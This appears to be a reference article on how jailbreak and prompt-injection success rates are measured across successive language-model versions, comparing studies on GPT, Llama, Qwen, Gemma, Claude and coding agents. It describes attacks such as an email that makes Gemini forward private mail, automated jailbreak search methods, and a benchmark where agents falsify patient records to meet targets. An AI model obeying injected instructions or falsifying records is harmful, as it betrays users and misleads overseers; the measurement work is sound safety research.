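# How the adversarial robustness of language models changes across updates, new tokenizers and retraining

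## What it means to track robustness across versions

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model behaves as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. For large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, researchers usually measure it by attacking a model many times and counting how often the attacks succeed. Each result applies only to the version tested, on the date of the test. Developers replace, retrain and adjust their models every few weeks or months, and the next version may be harder or easier to break. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same two families of automated attack succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three Anthropic models. Tracking robustness means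 repeating the measurement on successive versions in a way that lets readers distinguish changes in the model from changes in the test.

### Attacks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. The attacker is the person typing. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, and the model wrongly obeys them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a user who regularly asks Google's Gemini to summarise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email with an instruction to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. If the attack works, Gemini obeys the instruction when it retrieves the unread emails.

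The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker pass off one as the other. Terminology varies a little. Shi and colleagues call the email case "indirect" prompt injection and treat jailbreaks as a type of "direct" prompt injection, while many researchers call the hidden kind "prompt injection" and the other a "jailbreak".

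Someone or something has to decide whether an attack worked. This judge may be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain phrases, or a second language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J, which takes the model's response R and the original harmful request P and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate, or ASR, over n attacks is the average of those verdicts:

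ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

Suppose a tester tries each of 50 harmful requests four times, and the judge marks 20 of the 200 attempts as successful. The ASR is 20/200, or 10%. But those 20 successes may be spread over 12 different requests. If the tester counts a request as broken when any of its four attempts succeeds, the ASR is 12/50, or 24%. Researchers publish both kinds of figure as ASR.

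Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack drawn from a stated population, under stated conditions, succeeds by a stated criterion. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability. They give the analogy of a clinical trial, where no one would accept a comparison between a two-year survival rate under a new treatment and a three-year rate under the old one. A tester who compares 10% per attempt for last year's model with 24% per request for this year's makes the same mistake, and learns nothing about whether the model got worse.

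### What can change between versions

People who use a language model through a chatbot or an API (the interface by which other programs send requests to a model) are using a stack of parts, and a change in any of them can change the attack success rate (ASR). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that developers make after release into model, system and surface layers.

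The model layer consists of the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of response that people prefer. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from post-training. A developer can redo this stage on the same pretrained base, so two versions with nearly the same knowledge may refuse quite different requests. Developers also compress models through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Even a model whose weights anyone can download does not run identically everywhere. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI disclosed the precision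 at which it served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq, serving the same model, did not.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes, fits this scheme awkwardly. Abraham and Bucknall list it in the system layer, but a model learns its weights over one set of units, so a new tokenizer normally comes with new training.

A deployed system includes more than the model's weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions from the developer, placed ahead of the user's text. Filters, which are often smaller models, check inputs and outputs and can block a response that the main model would otherwise give. A router decides which of several models answers a request. Reasoning models also have a setting for how long they work on a problem before replying. Developers often adjust all of these, and a tester who records only the model name shown in the menu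 will miss such changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026, accidentally lowered another setting, and restored that second setting on 4 February. On 22 January, it revised the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality. In October 2025, it had described a router that moved sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected.

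Such adjustments can have unintended effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. In a case closer to safety, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Neither case included a measurement of adversarial robustness, but both show why testers cannot assume that a change made for another purpose has left robustness unchanged.

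The surface layer covers differences between the services through which people use the same model. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's API lacks, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The same attack on the same weights may therefore succeed through one service and fail through the other.

### Snapshots, aliases, upgrades and updates

A tester needs to know exactly what a model name refers to. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that stays the same even though the snapshot behind it may change. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent snapshot of that model. A name without a date can also refer to a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names starting with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6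 is itself a snapshot.

Some aliases change snapshots often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names through their APIs, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

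Pinning a snapshot helps, but it doesn't keep the whole system constant. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but warns that the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. Any of these could affect an attack. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. In September, it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Attack success rates measured for image-based attacks before that fix describe a system that no longer exists.

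In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) use "upgrade" for a major step to a new version and "update" for a minor change within a continuing one, and observe that some updates arrive without notice. After an upgrade, both versions usually remain available for a while, so a tester can attack them side by side. But an update behind an alias may remove the old version as soon as the new one appears.

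### Replay and fresh attacks

Testers can compare versions in two basic ways. In a replay, they run a stored set of attacks, unchanged, on the new version to see whether those attacks still work. In a fresh attack, they develop new attacks against the new version to see how hard it is to break for someone who has studied it. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

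In a hypothetical example, a tester chooses 100 harmful requests and spends a fixed budget developing one attack for each against version 1 of a model. Of these attacks, 30 succeed. When version 2 is released six months later, the tester replays the 100 stored attacks, and 6 succeed. The tester then spends the same budget developing 100 new attacks against version 2, and 42 succeed.

| Design | ASR on version 1 | ASR on version 2 | Apparent change |
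|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of attacks developed on version 1 | 30% | 6% | More robust |
| Fresh attacks developed on each version | 30% | 42% | Less robust |

Both rows are correct. The developer may have trained version 2 to refuse the attacks circulating against version 1. The same retraining, or a new ability such as reading images, may also have introduced weaknesses that none of the stored attacks exploits. Version 2 is then the better product for an operator worried about people pasting in known jailbreaks from a forum, but the worse one against a determined attacker.

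In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each generation's attacks on the others. Fresh attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and 33.7% on Gemma 3, but attacks from other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A tester using only the Gemma 2 attacks would have seen the attack success rate fall by more than half and concluded that robustness had improved. Mitra made three search runs per model, too few to establish statistical significance, and the success rates on Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Still, every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2.

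The Gemma results also show a bias in replay. A search keeps the attacks that work on its own target, so almost any other model will resist them better, even if it is no more robust overall. Attacks that Mitra developed on the three later generations succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, the oldest model, while fresh attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time. Google cannot have hardened Gemma 1 against the weaknesses of models that did not yet exist. A low replay rate on a new version is therefore weak evidence that the version is more robust in general. Testing the older model with attacks developed on the newer one is an easy way to see how much of the drop occurs simply because the models differ.

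Another remedy is to develop the stored attacks on a third model, as Liu and colleagues did, so that neither version is at a disadvantage. Chouldechova and colleagues call these transfer attacks, in contrast to direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target itself. Transfer attacks make the comparison fairer, but they reveal little about what an attacker could achieve by working on the target.

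Fresh attacks can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test set misses. Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they meet, against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Many defences that did well on the company's fixed test set failed once the attacks changed slightly. But attack methods also improve over time, which makes results from different dates hard to compare. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear. If a tester attacks version 1 with January's methods and version 2 with July's, the attack success rate may rise because the methods are better, even if the model's robustness has not changed. The tester has to use the same method and budget on both versions, so the old version must still be available.

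### Why early tests covered a single version

Much of the early research aimed to show that an attack was possible, or that it beat another attack, and one target was enough for that. The field's habits also came from an easier setting. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall that work on adversarial inputs began with spam filters and image classifiers, where the model stayed fixed and researchers often knew its architecture and training data. Language models behind an API change over time. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed noticeably within a few months. A result can now be out of date before readers see it. The main evaluation in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) dates from May. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the same attack was much less effective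 on it in a follow-up test.

Tests on hosted models are also hard to repeat. When a second team gets a lower ASR than the first, the cause may be a better judge, chance, a new snapshot behind the alias, or a filter that the developer added after reading the original paper. Rando and colleagues point out that outsiders are testing a whole system whose parts they cannot see and whose owner often does not report changes. Testers can often make a snapshot's output more consistent by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but this does not keep the snapshot in service, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one its published safety evaluation describes. Developers also retire old models, and once every host has withdrawn a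 snapshot, outsiders can no longer repeat old results on it or try new attacks for comparison.

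## Running the same tests on successive versions

The easiest way to compare versions is to run the same tests on all of them. Liu and colleagues did this for three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They first circulated their results in 2023, and the March 2026 journal version of the study covers 33 models. They conclude that a newer model is not reliably more robust than the one it replaces. Some later studies found that newer models are usually more robust. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies define robustness and which models they compare.

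| Family | Versions compared, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0613 (June 2023), 1106 (November 2023), 0125 (January 2024) |
| GPT-4 | 0613, 1106, 0125, 0409 (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May, August and November 2024 |
| Llama, 7–8 billion weights | 1, 2, 2 Chat, 3, 3 Instruct |
| Llama, 13 billion | 1, 2, 2 Chat |
| Llama, 65–70 billion | 1, 2, 2 Chat, 3, 3 Instruct |
| Qwen, 7–8 billion | 1.5 Chat, 2 Instruct, 2.5 Instruct, 3 |
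| Qwen, 32 billion | 1.5 Chat, 2.5 Instruct, 3 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 1.5 Chat, 2 Instruct, 2.5 Instruct |

Liu and colleagues tested each model on three tasks. In the classification task, the model labels short texts, for instance by marking a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Each query contains an instruction and a text, and in some runs also three worked examples. They altered each of these parts, alone and in combination. An altered instruction might end in a string of random characters, and an altered review might say "jovial" instead of "happy". Neither change affects the right answer, so a robust model should give the same label as for the original. They used five standard datasets and took the altered material from two existing collections, PromptBench and AdvGLUE.

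In the jailbreak task, three automated methods (GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP) use other language models to rewrite forbidden requests, and GPT-4 judges whether the target's response is harmful. In the hallucination task, the model sees one correct and one made-up answer and has to pick the correct one. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the made-up answers, and human annotators helped select them. This task measures whether a ready-made falsehood misleads the model, not how often the model makes things up on its own.

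### Clean score, robust score and drop rate

The clean test score (CTS) is a model's score on ordinary inputs, and the robust test score (RTS) is its score on adversarial ones. In the classification task, both are accuracies. In the jailbreak task, both are refusal rates: CTS for plain harmful requests, and RTS for requests that a jailbreak method has rewritten. RTS in that task is therefore one minus the attack success rate. The hallucination task has only an RTS. From the two scores, Liu and colleagues calculate the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of the clean score that a model loses under attack:

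PDR = (CTS − RTS) / CTS

The clearest example is GPT-3.5 on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The scores are for queries with a tampered instruction, an unaltered sentence and no worked examples.

| GPT-3.5 version | CTS | RTS | CTS − RTS | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 0.874 | 0.556 | 0.318 | 0.364 |
| 1106 | 0.189 | 0.038 | 0.151 | 0.799 |
| 0125 | 0.742 | 0.430 | 0.312 | 0.420 |

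Version 1106 has by far the worst PDR, at 0.80. But it lost only 15 points, about half as many as the other two, because its clean score was only 0.189. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would get about half the sentences right, so poor judgement of film reviews can't alone explain a score that low. Liu and colleagues found that version 1106's outputs often ignored the required answer format. Its PDR is therefore little guide to how often the attack turned a correct judgement of a review into a wrong one.

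The order of the other two versions is also uncertain. The study's full list of drop rates has 0.367 for version 0613 and 0.261 for version 0125, which would make the newer version more robust. But the scores quoted in its text give a drop rate of 0.420 for version 0125, which would make the newer version less robust.

PDR becomes erratic when the clean score is very low. On QNLI, another dataset with two labels, Llama 3 70B Instruct has a PDR of −6.336 when all three parts of the query are adversarial. A negative PDR means that the model did better on the adversarial inputs, and here its adversarial score was more than seven times its clean score. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the clean score must have been below 0.14. This is partly because the tokenizer splits one of the labels into five pieces, which complicates the scoring.

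A model that isn't doing the task at all can also have a low PDR. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 11 of the 13 Llama models have identical results in the runs with worked examples. Their PDR is 0.000 when only the instruction is adversarial and −0.246 when only the text is. Models with different training are unlikely to agree to three decimal places by chance, so most likely all 11 answered almost every item with the same label. The PDR would then be 0.000 because they kept giving that label when the instruction changed, and −0.246 because that label is correct more often in the adversarial set.

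The same problem affects the jailbreak scores. GPT-4 0613 refused 62.5% of the TAP attacks, fewer than any of its successors, yet its PDR under TAP was the lowest of the four GPT-4 versions, at −0.163, making it the most robust by that measure. Its PDR was low only because it refused even fewer of the plain harmful requests, 53.7%.

Liu and colleagues warn against using PDR alone. Reading RTS alongside CTS is safer. In runs with worked examples and a tampered instruction, GPT-4's accuracy on the dataset MNLI fell from 0.850 in version 0125 to 0.652 in version 0409. Its clean accuracy fell nearly as far, from 0.859 to 0.685. The newer version is clearly worse at the task, but the tampering accounts for little of the loss.

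### The GPT-3.5 version that was both best and worst

Version 1106 had the lowest classification scores of the three GPT-3.5 versions and resisted every jailbreak method best.

| Share of requests refused | 0613 | 1106 | 0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (CTS) | 71.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| GPTFuzz | 14.4% | 56.2% | 25.0% |
| PAIR | 25.0% | 36.3% | 23.1% |
| TAP | 28.7% | 38.7% | 28.7% |

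Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures hurt the model's performance on other tasks. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's announcement of GPTs, customised chatbots that users can build inside ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI mentions new systems for keeping those chatbots within its usage policies but does not explain how the systems affect other tasks, so the link to the classification scores is a guess.

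Liu and colleagues tested whether safety training could produce such a pattern by training Qwen2 7B Instruct further on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusals rose from 16.9% to 86.3% under PAIR and from 15.6% to 90.6% under TAP. Its accuracy on SST-2 without worked examples fell from 0.838 to 0.522, barely better than guessing, but rose on two datasets where it had been close to zero. The experiment shows that a single round of safety training can raise refusals and sharply reduce accuracy on a classification task. But they did not train a second copy on 20,000 harmless examples, so narrow retraining of any kind might do the same damage.

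Version 0125 refused nearly as many plain harmful requests as version 1106 and still classified 74.2% of the reviews correctly, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off.

Poor instruction-following could explain part of both results. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a role or work through several steps, and a model that fails to follow them may produce nothing harmful. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to judge jailbreaks, found that small models sometimes resisted attacks better than large ones because they lost track of the instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation for version 1106, because it also refused every plain harmful request, and those contain no complicated instructions. Stronger refusal training together with worse adherence to answer formats would fit all the scores, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

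### The weekly tests of early 2024

From 22 January 2024, Liu and colleagues also ran the classification task every week on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they lacked the time to repeat the jailbreaks weekly. For GPT-3.5 they used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI switched from version 0613 to version 0125 on 16 February. Its scores changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February. In the runs without worked examples, clean and robust scores both fell on three datasets and rose on QQP, a duplicate-question dataset. On RTE, the clean score held steady and the robust score rose.

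Both the preprint and the journal article date this turning point to February 2023. That must be a misprint for 2024, because in February 2023 the weekly tests had not begun and neither snapshot existed.

GPT-4's scores barely moved over the same weeks, which makes the model a useful control. If the testers had accidentally changed something in their setup, both models' scores would probably have shifted. GPT-3.5's scores kept fluctuating slightly after the switch, and Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have made further small updates. Checking this would have required running the pinned snapshot alongside the alias. If both fluctuated equally, the cause would be ordinary randomness in a hosted model.

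The alias went straight from version 0613 to version 0125, so customers who relied on it never received version 1106. Version 0125 refused 97.5% of plain harmful requests, up from 71.3% for version 0613, and did about as well as version 0613 against PAIR and TAP. But three of the five clean classification scores fell in the week of the switch, so someone monitoring only those scores would have wrongly reported a decline in robustness.

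### How far the results can be trusted

The Llama results should be read with the most caution, because Liu and colleagues compare base models, which have had no post-training, with chat models, which have. A base model continues a text instead of answering a request, and nobody has trained it to refuse. Yet the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, a base model, was scored as rejecting 96.9% of plain harmful requests, and the base version of Llama 2 at that size has the highest robustness scores of any Llama model. It was scored as refusing 88.8% of PAIR attacks, compared with 43.1% for Llama 2 Chat. Most likely, the base models rambled or repeated the request, and the judge found nothing harmful in the result. The test counts such output as harmless even though the model has no safeguard for an attack to break.

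The comparison becomes fairer if it includes only the models that Meta had trained as assistants.

| Share of attacks refused | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Llama 3 Instruct 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 76.2% | 68.1% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| PAIR | 43.1% | 58.8% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| TAP | 55.6% | 68.1% | 56.9% | 46.9% |

Llama 3 does better in four of these six comparisons, which hardly supports the paper's claim that the Llama 3 models are much worse on all tasks. The paper also says that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model was the most resistant model of its size under all attacks, but it was the least resistant by the paper's own scores.

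A similar problem affects the hallucination task, where random guessing scores 0.5. The three 13-billion-parameter Llama models score between 0.475 and 0.579 on all three datasets, so close to chance that the differences between them mean little. The GPT models score well above chance, and here too the newest version isn't always the best. GPT-4o improved on dialogue and question answering with each version, but its score on summaries fell from 0.811 in August 2024 to 0.602 in November.

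Most of the attacks are also old. AdvGLUE dates from 2021 and targeted the much smaller language models of the time, and all three jailbreak methods date from 2023. Developers have had years to train against published attacks. A model may also have seen the test items themselves during training. Liu and colleagues think this unlikely, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI and Meta have not released their training data. The researchers used existing classification attacks largely because weeks of queries to GPT models were expensive.

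It is unclear whether the jailbreak task is a replay. PAIR normally refines each attack using the target's replies, so each version would face new attacks. Liu and colleagues describe this refinement, but they also write of building jailbreak datasets with the three methods, which suggests they prepared the attacks in advance.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, with a prompt from an earlier benchmark, JailbreakRadar. Huang and colleagues tested that benchmark's judging method, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 330 responses that people had labelled. It caught 98.6% of the real successes, but only 23.6% of the responses it marked as successes were real ones. Huang and colleagues had removed the obvious refusals, so the method would do better on an ordinary mixture. Still, if GPT-4 was similarly lenient, Liu and colleagues' study overstates how often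 the attacks worked. Comparisons between versions would be less affected, unless one version gives more answers that sound cooperative but are useless.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Almost all the jailbreak scores for the GPT models are multiples of 1/160, which suggests about 160 requests per test. At that size, a refusal rate of 25% has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 160), or about 3.4 percentage points. GPT-3.5's change under PAIR, from 25.0% in version 0613 to 23.1% in version 0125, is smaller than that, while its rise under GPTFuzz, from 14.4% to 56.2%, is far larger. The reported standard deviations are mostly below 3.4 points, but they come from three runs on the same requests, so they don't measure how much the results would change with different requests.

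### A broader set of jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues compared versions with more attack methods and a stricter judge. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests and ran the resulting 660 stored attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. Their judge, a small model trained for the purpose, counts an attack as successful only if the response fully answers the original request. It agreed with human labels on 95% of the same 330 hard cases. They found that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family.

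Their design favours that result, because wherever a method needed a model to develop its attacks on, they used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini, both now old. As in the Gemma cross-tests, this gave an advantage to models on which nobody had tuned the attacks, including the newer ones. This can't explain the whole trend, because some of the 11 methods use a fixed disguise or a hand-written prompt and need no tuning. But a developer can train a model to recognise a published disguise. The falling success rates are therefore good evidence that newer models resist known jailbreaks better, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks their developers have not seen.

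### Matched generations of coding agents

A fair comparison also has to account for ability, as the results for GPT-3.5 version 1106 showed. A model may avoid harm because it recognises an attack or because it can't do the task. Dividing by a clean score, as PDR does, separates these two causes poorly. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a better method for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs on a user's behalf.

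Feng and colleagues wrote 212 tasks that each contain a trap. In some, the user directly asks for something harmful, and in others, a file, search result or other material that the agent reads contains a harmful instruction or misleading information. A program then checks what happened, for example whether a fake password planted in the test environment reached an outside server. Each task has a twin that requires much the same work without the trap. They ran every task and every twin four times. A task counts towards a model's safety score only if the model completed the twin all four times, and the attack counts as successful if any of the four runs on the trapped task caused harm.

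This rule makes generations harder to compare, because a more capable model qualifies for more tasks, and the additional ones may be harder or easier to handle safely. Feng and colleagues therefore compared two generations only on cases where both models had passed the twin. A case is one task in one harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions.

| | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 |
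|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 812 | 719 |
| Both versions caused harm | 388 | 176 |
| Only the older version did | 310 | 227 |
| Only the newer version did | 5 | 7 |
| Neither did | 109 | 309 |

The share of cases with harm fell from 86% to 48% for Qwen and from 56% to 25% for Opus. Counts of the changes in both directions show that the newer versions caused almost no negative flips, the engineering term for cases that worked before an update and fail after it. The percentages alone don't show this, because a fall of 31 points could also result from fixing 40% of the cases and breaking another 9%. A company that depended on the newly broken cases would then be worse off after the upgrade.

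OpenAI's models improved less. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell by 7 to 10 points in each of the four harnesses that Feng and colleagues tried. In the 465 cases where both versions caused harm at least once, the older version did so in 93.6% of runs and the newer one in 89.0%. The corresponding rates for Opus were 95.0% and 76.6%. Feng and colleagues don't report how many cases were fixed or newly broken for GPT.

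The settings differed across generations. In one harness, Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and Opus 4.8 ran with it. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower reasoning setting than GPT-5.5. In a separate check on Opus 4.8, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23% when reasoning was turned on, although the temperature also changed. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the improvement in Opus. Reasoning settings matter more for GPT because its whole improvement is under 10 points.

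The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the newer Qwen model's improvement. While building the benchmark, Feng and colleagues tried each task on Qwen3.5-4B and generally aimed for traps that caught it. Tasks that exploit the weaknesses of one Qwen3.5 model probably also work against the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which would make a later generation look better by comparison. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to Opus, which improved nearly as much.

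Successive versions have to be tested in the same harness for their results to be comparable. The success rate against GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 28.4% in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, even though the model completed 96.2% of the twins in both. That gap is larger than the gap between any two generations in the table above. A tester who changed harnesses between versions could easily mistake the effect of the harness for a change in the model's robustness.

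An overall rate can also hide where a model improved. Attacks hidden in the agent's surroundings had a success rate 40.4 points lower against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6, but for harmful requests from the user the rate was only 20.6 points lower. Someone who tested only jailbreaks would have missed the larger gain, in resistance to prompt injection and similar attacks.

### Why one pair of versions is not enough

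*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much chance can affect a comparison of two versions. The benchmark gives an agent a performance target that it may be unable to reach honestly. In one scenario, the agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible, and it has permission to edit the medical records. The benchmark tests whether the agent will falsify them. There is no attacker, so this measures behaviour under pressure rather than adversarial robustness, but the statistical problem is the same.

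Li and colleagues ran 40 such scenarios, each in two wordings, on current models from nine product families and on their predecessors. Misconduct became less frequent in five families and more frequent in four. Because both versions faced the same scenarios, the researchers could estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the scenarios and recalculating the difference. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. The misconduct rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Even Gemini's fall from 55.6% to 43.8% could have been chance, so the five-to-four split is little evidence of a general trend. A test with only 40 scenarios can detect a large regression but will miss moderate ones, even when it runs the same scenarios on both versions.

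Li and colleagues also scored how serious the misconduct was. Severity fell clearly in the Gemini, GLM and MiniMax families, although none of them showed a clear fall in the number of bad runs. Most jailbreak studies record only success or failure, so they would miss a change in severity.

Comparing only two versions, however well matched, can't reveal a trend. GPT-3.5's refusal rate under GPTFuzz rose from 14.4% to 56.2%, then fell to 25.0%. Comparing the first two versions would show a large improvement, comparing the last two a serious regression, and comparing the first and last a modest gain. GPT-4's refusal rate under the same method rose from 20.6% to 33.8% and then 53.7%, but dropped to 13.7% in version 0409, so extrapolating from the first three versions would have given a badly wrong prediction for the fourth.

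Both of the newer agent studies compare two versions at a time, and some of their pairs skip a release. Feng and colleagues compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8, and Li and colleagues compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7. Their results are reliable for choosing between those particular models, but they don't show whether the improvement was steady or whether a version in between was worse than both.

### Why the studies disagree

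On jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues tested the first and last versions of each of the three GPT families with three jailbreak methods, giving nine comparisons. The last version refused more attacks in six of them, fewer in two, and the same share in one. Together with the four out of six for Llama's chat models, these results slightly favour the view that newer versions resist known jailbreaks better. Liu and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion is based largely on the classification task and on including base models.

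Jailbreaks test whether a model recognises that it should not do what the user asks, while tampered classification tasks, such as labelling an altered film review, test whether it can do what the user asks despite a distraction. Developers have strong reasons to work on the first ability and few to work on the second, so it would not be surprising if only jailbreak resistance improved. GPT-4o fits this pattern. From May to November 2024, its refusals rose under all three jailbreak methods, while its accuracy on QNLI with a tampered instruction fell from 0.889 to 0.830.

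The answer also depends on whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o are treated as one family or two. The last GPT-4 version, from April 2024, refused 63.4% of PAIR attacks and 71.9% of TAP attacks. The first GPT-4o version, a month later, refused 10.6% and 21.3%. GPT-4o then became steadily more resistant, but by November 2024 it still refused only 22.5% and 35.0%. Under GPTFuzz the order was reversed, with GPT-4o refusing 55.0% of attacks and the last GPT-4 version 13.7%. A study that follows each family separately will report progress for GPT-4o, although a customer who moved to it from GPT-4 became more exposed to PAIR and TAP and less exposed to GPTFuzz.

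## Attacking each new version afresh

Most of the comparisons so far used attacks prepared in advance. Two studies from 2026 instead searched for new jailbreaks on every version, one on four generations of Google's Gemma models and the other on three Anthropic models. Both found a newer model that was easier to break than its predecessor. But other things changed along with the version, including the size of the Gemma models and the tool used to attack the Anthropic ones, so the direction of the changes in robustness is better established than their magnitude.

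### A new search on each Gemma generation

Mitra (2026) first published the Gemma study as *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, then revised it in November under the title *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. It covers one model from each of four generations, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion weights. An evolutionary search altered and recombined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400. The search sorted the resulting attacks into a grid by style, disguise and harm category and kept only the attack in each cell that worked best on the model under test, so that variants of one trick did not crowd out the rest. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses.

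The ASR here is the share of stored attacks that succeeded. Each run tried about 10,000 candidates and discarded most of them, so the ASR describes the best attack found in each cell, not a typical attempt. Mitra ran the search three times per model and averaged the results. As a baseline, Mitra sent each model the 400 requests unaltered.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
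| Unaltered requests: harmful responses | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Fresh attacks: harmful responses | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Fresh attacks: all responses except refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

The original paper counted every response except a refusal as a success and reported the resulting figures, shown in the bottom row, as the ASR. A model therefore counted as broken even if it answered a disguised request with harmless remarks or nonsense. The November revision counts only responses that the judge marked as harmful, which cuts the rates for fresh attacks by half to two thirds. Gemma 3 is the weakest and Gemma 4 the strongest under either rule.

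The new rule measures something more relevant, but the judge applies it less reliably. Mitra had a larger Llama model rejudge 52 of the responses. The two judges agreed 96.2% of the time on whether the model had refused, but their agreement on whether the content was harmful was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The search may also amplify the judge's mistakes, because it keeps attacks whose responses the judge wrongly marks as harmful. The ASR for fresh attacks is therefore probably somewhat too high on every generation.

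### Why three runs cannot reach significance

The original paper reported the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.030. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally robust. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Mitra withdrew the claim in the revision because an exact test with three runs per model cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.030.

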